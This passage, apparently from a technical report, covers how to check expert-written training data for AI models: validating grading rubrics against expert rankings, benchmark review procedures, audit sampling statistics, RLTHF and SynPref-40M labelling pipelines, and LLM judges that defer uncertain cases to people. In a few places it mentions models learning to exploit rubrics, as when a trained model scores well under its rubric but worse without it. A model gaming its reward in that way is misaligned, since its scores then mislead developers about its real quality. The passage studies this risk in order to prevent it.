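Experts would probably rank the short correct warfarin answer first, the padded correct one second, the one that stops after the bleeding risk third, and the dangerous one last. Of the six pairs these four answers make, the original rubric puts two in the right order, ties one and reverses three. The repaired rubric gets five right and ties one.

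Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, checked their rubric against expert grades before using it in training. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2, based on whether the documents each query retrieved answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping the key names and dates, being specific, and being well formed. An LLM judge scored queries on those criteria. The researchers would use the rubric in training only if it ranked strong queries above weak ones, as the experts had, and its scores tracked the experts' grades.

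The table shows how often each method put the right document among the top three results, on 9,000 test questions.

| Method | Right document in the top three |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% |
| Model trained on a yes-or-no reward | 67.96% |
| Model trained on an automatic graded reward | 71.94% |
| The same, plus the expert rubric | 74.00% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points is over the yes-or-no reward, which made the model perform worse than it did with no rewriting. The gain over no rewriting is 2 points. That is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but the training runs weren't repeated, so we don't know how much results vary between runs. Two judge models from other model families, which never saw the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher.

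This is good evidence that an expert rubric can help, but much weaker evidence for the admission test. Bansal and colleagues report no score for how well the rubric reproduced the experts' order. They also took the judge's worked examples from the same 100 or so graded queries, so the rubric may have had an easier test than new queries would have given it. They didn't train a model on a rubric that had failed the test, which would have shown whether admission matters. The questions came from a public collection of general search queries, so the result doesn't show how the method works on financial questions.

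A small test also leaves wide uncertainty. If a rubric orders 30 of 40 pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. A rubric that ordered pairs at random would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 tests, so the result rules out a worthless rubric, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a mediocre rubric from a good one. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way would take about 290 pairs.

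The interval also assumes 40 independent pairs. Ten ranked answers make 45 pairs, but each answer appears in nine of them, so one unusual answer can affect many results at once. Ranking ten answers to one question is therefore less informative than ranking a few answers to each of many questions.

A developer may only have the budget for four ranked answers per rubric. Four answers are enough to reject many bad rubrics, because a random order matches the experts' order only one time in 24. But if the author tests ten versions of a worthless rubric on the same four answers, there is about a 35% chance that at least one version will pass. Each revision should be tested on new answers.

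The developer should also repeat the test during training, because a rubric that ranks the starting model's answers correctly might fail on the answers the model learns to write later. The trained model that did well when judged with the rubric but lost when judged without it suggests that this can happen.

### How benchmarks review their rubrics

Little is public about how developers check training rubrics, but several benchmarks describe their procedures. *RubricBench* has 1,147 pairs of answers with a rubric for each. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, has 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine.

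| | *RubricBench* | *Xpertbench* |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Two annotators, working independently | A language model, using an expert's reference answer |
| Revision | A senior reviewer merges the two versions | An expert rewrites and weights the criteria |
| Review | A check for contradictions, overlap and irrelevant criteria | At least one more expert in the field, until no problems remain |
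| Further checks | Spot checks, and tests on new model answers | Senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks |
| Typical size | 4 to 6 criteria | 15 to 40 criteria |

*RubricBench*'s procedure is better at finding missing criteria, because a requirement that one annotator forgets may appear in the other's version. An *Xpertbench* reviewer sees a finished list and can easily check whether each item is true, but has to notice any missing criteria without help. Omissions are harder to notice when the list starts from a model's draft, since the models tested in *RubricBench* missed about half or more of the human criteria.

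*RubricBench* also has a weakness, because its senior reviewer keeps only the criteria on which the annotators agree. If two pharmacists write criteria and only one knows about a rare drug interaction, the rubric may lose the criterion that most needed an expert. It would be better for the reviewer to investigate every criterion that only one annotator wrote.

The finished *RubricBench* rubrics work well. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference on 58% of pairs when it used its own rubric and on 85% when it used the human rubric. On a sample of 100 pairs, people scored 92% with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which length, layout or tone could mislead a judge, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The results don't show which stage of the review made the rubrics effective.

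*Xpertbench* reports a score of 52% for how well its LLM judge matches experts, calculated as the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. If there were no ties, this means they agreed 76% of the time. The score describes the judge more than the rubrics. ByteDance also runs the platform that recruited the experts and sells data they produce, so it has an interest in presenting their work as reliable.

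Reviewing every criterion by hand takes a lot of time in larger projects. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark from 2025, has 48,562 criteria written by physicians for 5,000 conversations, according to Mehta and colleagues. At two minutes each, reading them all once would take about 1,600 hours, and testing them on answers would take far longer. Auditing a random sample could provide an estimate of how many are faulty. The auditor should count faulty criteria and faulty rubrics separately, because one bad criterion can spoil a rubric even if its other nine are fine.

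### Training on carefully checked rubrics

The most detailed results for training on expert rubrics come from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells expert data. They had experts write 1,000 training prompts, mostly business writing and planning tasks, with 10 to 40 criteria each. The expert who wrote each rubric tested its criteria on an LLM judge, a second expert reviewed it, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the prompts, using the share of criteria met as the reward.

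| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on prompts held back from training | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the held-back prompts, the small model nearly matched an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9% of the criteria. The gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge are more convincing, because other organisations wrote those tests and Mehta and colleagues didn't use them in training. The model improved most at remembering instructions over a long conversation, although every training prompt was a single message.

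Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics are worth their price, and the experiment doesn't establish that. Mehta and colleagues trained no comparison model on model-written rubrics, or on expert rubrics without the extra checks. They compare their gain on AdvancedIF with the 6.7 points another team gained from synthetic rubrics for human-written prompts, but acknowledge that the models and training methods differed. They ran the training only once and warn that the exact figures could change in another run. They read a sample of answers for signs that the model had learned to exploit the rubrics, and found no systematic decline in quality.

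The results show that a small set of carefully checked rubrics can train a model well. To find out what the checking contributes, a developer could train one model on rubrics that passed every test and another on first drafts of the same rubrics, then have experts compare the models' answers without using either version of the rubrics.

### Errors that reviewers missed

Expert review misses many errors, even in tests that should be easier to check than a rubric. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of how well AI agents solve real programming problems, are broken.

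Even if few criteria are faulty, many rubrics can be, because each rubric contains many criteria. If 3% of criteria are faulty and the faults are independent, a rubric with 19 criteria, the median in the ComplexConstraints data, has a 44% chance of containing at least one faulty criterion.

But the 42% and 30% figures don't predict how many training rubrics are faulty. Authors make benchmark items difficult on purpose, and they are more likely to make mistakes when writing difficult items. Public benchmarks also get far more scrutiny than training rubrics, because every developer wants to know why its model failed. If 30% of a test's tasks reject every solution, and a model solves 90% of the sound ones, about 81% of its failures will be on broken tasks, so anyone who reads the failures will soon notice. Few people outside a company ever see its training rubrics, so errors in them can last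 longer.

The same rubric error can also have different effects in a benchmark and in training. A criterion that no answer can meet lowers every model's benchmark score but does little harm in GRPO, because every answer loses the same points. A criterion that is too generous to some bad answers may go unnoticed in a benchmark, because nobody investigates a pass, but in training it teaches the model to write more of those answers.

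Reviewers of a training rubric need to read the answers that score highest as well as those that fail. Low scores from a strong model can reveal criteria that are too strict or impossible to meet. The highest-scoring answers can reveal criteria that are too generous, which matters because training makes such answers more common.

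## Dividing review time between random samples and flagged items

Automated checks on preference labels, demonstrations and rubrics usually flag more suspect items than reviewers have time to read. Reviewers find many errors among the flagged items, but they don't learn how many the checks missed. They can estimate that number from a random sample, but most of the items in it are fine.

Suppose a batch of 100,000 items contains 8,000 errors, and a check flags 60% of the wrong items and 10% of the good ones.

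| | Wrong | Good | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,800 | 9,200 | 14,000 | 34% |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 82,800 | 86,000 | 3.7% |
| Whole batch | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 | 8% |

If reviewers have time for 2,000 items and take them all from the flagged group, they find about 686 errors. If they draw 2,000 from the whole batch, they find about 160. (This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they aren't, the earlier correction for their mistakes applies to each group separately.)

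But the 686 errors found in the flagged items can't be used to estimate how many errors are in the 86,000 unflagged items. In the example there are 3,200, but reviewers would have found the same 686 if there were none or 20,000. The random sample of 2,000 items gives an estimated error rate of 8% for the whole batch, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points.

### Using the check to sharpen a random audit

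Prediction-powered inference combines human verdicts on a few items with a model's predictions for all of them. To estimate an error rate, let f be 1 for a flagged item and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if a reviewer finds the item wrong and 0 otherwise. With N items in the batch and n in the random audit, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (y − f)

where the first sum covers the batch and the second covers the audit. The first term is the share of the batch that the check flags, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because the check makes mistakes. The second term uses the audit to correct for those mistakes. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this the difference estimator.

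Suppose reviewers find that 8.5% of the audited items are wrong, and the check flagged 15% of the audited items but only 14% of the batch. The estimated error rate for the batch is 14% + 8.5% − 15%, or 7.5%. By chance, the audit's share of flagged items was one percentage point too high, so the formula subtracts a full point from the audited error rate.

That is too much. A flagged item has a 34.3% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one has a 3.7% chance, so an extra point of flagged items adds only about 0.31 points of errors. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a tuning factor, λ (the Greek letter lambda):

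estimate = audit error rate + λ × (batch flag rate − audit flag rate)

Setting λ to 1 gives the untuned estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves out the check. Here the best value is about 0.31, which is the difference between the two groups' error rates, and it gives an estimate of 8.2%.

The number of reviews needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the variance per item. For plain random sampling, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. For the untuned estimate, it is the variance of y − f, which equals 1 for the 3.2% of items that are missed errors, −1 for the 9.2% that are false alarms, and 0 for the rest:

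0.032 + 0.092 − (0.08 − 0.14)² = 0.1204

The untuned estimate needs 64% more reviews than the plain estimate, which ignores the check. Tuning reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times the plain estimate's, where ρ is the correlation between being flagged and being wrong. Here ρ is 0.39, so the tuned estimate needs about 15% fewer reviews than the plain one.

In a small audit, even that saving can be false. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that if the developer chooses λ from the same few reviews used for the estimate, a common variance formula always shows an improvement over plain sampling, even if the check is useless. Taking λ from an earlier batch would be safer. The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, so an outdated value reduces precision but introduces no bias.

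A check can also be informative for only some items. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) constructs a case where tuning doesn't help but using only the predictions above a cutoff does. For expert data, a developer could estimate λ separately for each subject, in case the check is informative for contract law but not for pharmacology.

### Sampling the two groups at different rates

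The developer can save more review time by deciding in advance how many items to draw from each group. The estimate is most precise when the number drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its items, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate of p. These products are 14,000 × 0.475 for the flagged group and 86,000 × 0.189 for the unflagged one, so reviewers should read about 580 flagged items and 1,420 unflagged ones.

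They would then find about 199 errors among the flagged items and 53 among the unflagged. The developer can't pool these counts directly, because the two groups were sampled at different rates. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for unequal sampling by dividing each reviewed item's error by the probability of drawing that item. Each flagged item in the sample represents about 24 items in the batch, and each unflagged item represents about 61. The estimated total is 199 × 24.1 + 53 × 60.6, or about 8,000 errors. Reviewing only flagged items can't produce an estimate for the whole batch, because unflagged items would have no chance of selection and so couldn't contribute to this sum.

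This division needs about 29% fewer reviews than plain random sampling. If r is the check's recall (the share of errors it flags) and s is the share of good items it flags, the fraction of reviews still needed is

(√(r × s) + √((1 − r) × (1 − s)))²

which is 0.71 here. The formula assumes that all reviews cost the same and that the sample is a small part of the batch. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats a related problem, in which a fixed budget has to pay for labels that vary in informativeness, and likewise designs the sampling rule and the estimator together.

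The most precise division is not necessarily the most useful one, because the developer also wants to find errors.

| Flagged items read | Unflagged items read | Errors found | Margin on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drawn at random from the whole batch | | 160 | ±1.2 points |
| 580 | 1,420 | 252 | ±1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 380 | ±1.1 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 533 | ±1.5 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 625 | ±2.3 |
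| 2,000 | 0 | 686 | unknown |

Splitting reviews evenly between random samples and flagged items finds more than twice as many errors as a purely random audit and measures the error rate slightly more precisely. A purely random audit is therefore hard to justify for this check once the developer has the flags. Moving the 200 random reviews to flagged items as well would find about 61 more errors, but the developer would have no estimate of the error rate.

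### Why the check helps more with finding errors than with counting them

A flagged item is 4.3 times as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen one, so reviewing flagged items finds errors faster. The flags help less with estimating the error rate, reducing the number of reviews needed by only 15% to 29%, because most of the uncertainty about which items are wrong remains after the check has run. A flagged item is still about twice as likely to be good as wrong, and 3,200 errors are spread among the 86,000 items that the software did not flag.

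*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides the variance into prediction noise, which shrinks as the software scores more items, and residual noise, which shrinks only as people review more. With 100,000 scored items, almost all the variance is residual. Better checks reduce it:

| Errors flagged | Good items flagged | Errors in 2,000 flagged items | Reviews saved by tuning | Reviews saved by the best division |
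|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 686 | 15% | 29% |
| 60% | 2% | 1,446 | 40% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 878 | 34% | 64% |
| 90% | 2% | 1,593 | 69% | 80% |

A developer who mainly wants to find errors should first reduce false alarms, because that more than doubles the number of errors found in this example. Raising recall has a larger effect than reducing false alarms on the best division of review time, because it leaves fewer errors in the large unflagged group.

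### RLTHF: people label the pairs that confuse a reward model

RLTHF, the method from Xu and colleagues whose label-flipping test came up earlier, sends selected preference pairs to people and leaves the rest to models:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The software trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by reward gap.
3. It flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
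4. It trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that the old reward model supported well.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

The process ran on a random quarter of each dataset, and each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter. In total, it used human labels for 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of the full TL;DR dataset (about 6,500). Accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. On HH-RLHF, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair, and on TL;DR 5.3 times as much.

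Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the different sets of labels. The table shows these models' win rates against the model before preference training, measured as in the flipping test.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

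RLTHF even did better than using human labels for every pair, but the experiment involved no reviewers. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, after the flipping described earlier. Xu and colleagues flipped them because wrong human labels tended to fall among the same difficult pairs that RLTHF selects. A real project would not have these corrected labels, and its reviewers would probably make many of their mistakes on those difficult pairs. RLTHF's advantage over random labelling may therefore be smaller in practice.

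The improvement also depended on how Xu and colleagues used the labels, not only on which pairs they chose. In a separate test, they started from the labels of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. Five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% when they repeated the human labels and left out the doubtful model labels, but only to 75.8% when they did neither. Most of the benefit came from using a few corrections to retrain the model that labels everything else, so a developer who only corrects the flagged items shouldn't expect the same improvement.

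In RLTHF, people also check a few of the pairs on which the reward model most strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels, fewer than 0.1% of the data. This check can reveal that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task. Because the pairs aren't chosen at random, a developer using RLTHF would still need a random audit to estimate the final error rate.

### SynPref-40M: a small human-checked set guides millions of labels

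*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project at Skywork AI. The team built SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and kept 26 million after curation.

In the first stage, people checked a "gold" set of pairs using search engines and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. The software trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the gold set. For each pair that the reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence, the software found up to eight similar unchecked pairs. Language models then labelled these, using the closest human-checked pairs as examples. This stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs.

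The second stage had no human reviewers. The software could keep a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it, and language models decided the cases where the reward model disagreed. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, served as another filter.

The amount of human work is unclear. The paper reports that humans fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but also that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which is only 80,000 to 120,000 labels. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would have cost $8,000 to $84,000.

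After eight rounds, reward models trained with human guidance averaged 83 points across benchmarks, compared with 74 to 75 for models trained on data that only software had filtered. In a separate test, reviewers who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and language models raised it by 3.2.

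Liu and colleagues also had people judge random samples of the labels the software had kept and those it had flipped. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When two older public reward models were used as the filter, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the flipped ones. Based on the earlier comparison, flipping is better than removal at 92% precision but worse at 60%, so a developer needs this kind of sample before choosing between them.

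The paper doesn't give the size of these samples, and the people who built the dataset ran all the checks. The annotators also prioritized pairs with clear answers and discarded those they couldn't decide. The project didn't pay for specialist annotation, and the paper recommends language models with tools for questions beyond the annotators' knowledge. The paper is therefore of little help in deciding how to review the work of pharmacists or lawyers.

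### When an LLM judge should hand a decision to a person

RLTHF and SynPref-40M use reward models to decide where human effort should go. Several papers from 2026 instead have an LLM judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest on. The main problem is choosing how confident the judge must be to decide a case itself.

Zeng and colleagues use two thresholds to divide items into three groups. A fast model labels the items it is most certain about, a slower reasoning model labels the middle group, and people label the rest. To set the thresholds, the developer has people label a calibration set and estimates the error rate for each possible pair. The software then picks the cheapest pair whose error rate is below a chosen limit with 95% confidence.

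With a limit of 5%, the average error rate on five benchmarks in mathematics, logic, coding and general knowledge was between 3.3% and 4.5%. The reported savings ranged from 46% to 86% of the cost of having people label everything. But the human labels were the benchmarks' own answers, and the cost of an expert was set equal to that of a model generating 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. The savings also leave out the cost of labeling the calibration set. None of the benchmarks involved preferences.

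In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when it is uncertain about a case and leaves the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The method limits the error rate only among the cases the judge decides. If the judge decides 60% of cases with a 5% error rate and people decide the rest perfectly, the overall error rate is 3%. The paper didn't test the method with real reviewers deciding the remaining cases, so it doesn't show how accurate they would be on these difficult cases.

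These methods work only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which passes uncertain cases to a stronger model, found that on prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge it tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance. Much expert writing has no reference answer, so a developer should first test the judge's confidence on a random sample of the project's own items.

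Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share a bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do in that case. Suppose a preference label has a 92% chance of being correct, and each judge approves 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If the judges' mistakes are independent, two approvals raise the chance to 99.6%. But if the label favours a long answer and both judges are biased toward length, they may approve 90% of wrong labels too. Two approvals would then leave the chance at 92%.

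JABER jointly estimates whether the label is correct and whether the judges are biased. After each verdict, it chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another inspection, obtain a new label, send the item for a final decision or leave it unresolved. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of errors and reviews by an average of 4.65% compared with estimating the two separately. The gain is modest, and it assumes that the developer knows how the biases behave. A simpler way to apply the idea is to send an item to a different kind of reviewer after one or two approvals, instead of adding more judges of the same kind.

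An LLM judge can also leave part of a decision to a person. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a judge that narrows several answers to a shortlist likely to contain the one people prefer, and picks a winner only when it can do so reliably. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) applies the idea to long documents by having an AI assess a set of factors and a person review only the few that matter most for the final decision. For a forty-page legal memo, a senior lawyer might check the reading of one disputed clause while software checks the citations. This could save far more time than choosing which whole memos to read, but the developer would need to audit some complete memos to catch problems outside the listed factors.

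Reviewers should give their verdict before they see the judge's, as they should with AI critics. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) gives a further reason. If the developer uses hurried approvals to calibrate the judge, the judge's own mistakes enter the calibration data as human labels and the errors compound.

### When contributors adapt to the check

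The check's 60% recall in the example applies to a particular batch. Recall can fall when the guidelines change, when a new model writes the answers, or when contributors learn what triggers a flag. Contributors have a strong reason to learn this if flags affect their pay or lead to rejected work. A pharmacist whose short answers keep getting flagged may start to pad them, which avoids the flags without correcting any doses.

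Suppose recall falls to 30% while the true error rate stays at 8% and the check still flags 10% of good items. It now flags 2,400 errors and 9,200 good items, so the share of flagged items drops from 14% to 11.6%. To the developer, this looks like an improvement. Applying the earlier correction formula with the old recall makes it look even better:

(11.6% − 10%) / (60% − 10%) = 3.2%

The number of unflagged errors has risen from 3,200 to 5,600. Reviewing only flagged items can't show this increase, although the fall in the share of flagged items that are wrong, from 34% to 21%, is a warning sign. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain about 63 errors instead of 37, which is usually enough to notice the change.

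The random sample has to come from new work, because old audited items show how the check performed before contributors adapted to it, and planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. RLTHF and SynPref-40M can't show how serious a problem this adaptation is, because both used public datasets whose contributors had no opportunity to react to the check.

If the check becomes less accurate, automatic decisions suffer more than estimates from a fresh audit. The tuned estimate remains correct on average, and only its margin of error widens. The error limit that Zeng and colleagues prove for automatic decisions holds only if new items resemble the calibration set, so the developer has to recalibrate the thresholds when contributors change how they write.

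If reviewers read only flagged items and the developer retrains the check on their verdicts, the check gets better at recognising errors it already caught, but its training data includes none of the errors it missed. The developer should therefore add part of the random sample to the training data and use a separate part to measure recall.

A developer can reduce the incentive to game the check that flags items by basing pay on a reviewer's verdict instead of the flag. Reviewers should also read some unflagged items, without knowing which items were flagged. Contributors then gain less by avoiding flags, because a reviewer may read the item anyway.

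### Mostly random or mostly automated

The best argument for mostly random review is that correcting individual errors barely changes a large batch. Correcting the 686 errors found in 2,000 flagged items lowers the error rate only from 8% to 7.3%. If a random sample shows that the rate is 8% when the contract allows 3%, the developer can send back the whole batch, and discovering an unclear guideline can prevent thousands of errors in the next one. Random review also finds kinds of mistakes that the flagging method wasn't designed to detect.

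The argument for mostly automated review is that measuring an error rate doesn't correct the errors. A random audit of 2,000 items leaves 7,840 of the 8,000 errors in the data. Five hundred random items already give a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, and another 1,500 only narrow it to 1.2, which may not change any decision. With a larger budget, such as the 60,000 hours given at the start, reviewers can do 30,000 two-hour reviews. They would find about 5,400 errors by reading all 14,000 flagged items and 16,000 unflagged ones, compared with 2,400 in a random 30,000. Automated judges are also improving quickly, so their recall and precision should rise.

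Most review time should go to random samples early in a project, when nobody knows the check's recall, and whenever the results will be used to decide whether to accept a batch or pay a supplier. Random samples also suit large sets of preference labels, where a few hundred scattered errors do little harm. Flagged items should get more time once recent audits have shown that the check works on this kind of task, especially for demonstrations and rubrics, where one mistake can teach a model a dangerous dose. If the check is no better than the one in the example, an even split is a sensible default after the first batch.

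Reviewers should review some unflagged items in every batch, however they divide their time. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about seven errors, too few to tell whether the check is slowly getting worse. In a six-week contract, a developer could combine the unflagged samples from two or three weeks to measure recall more precisely, but would then take longer to notice a sudden change.
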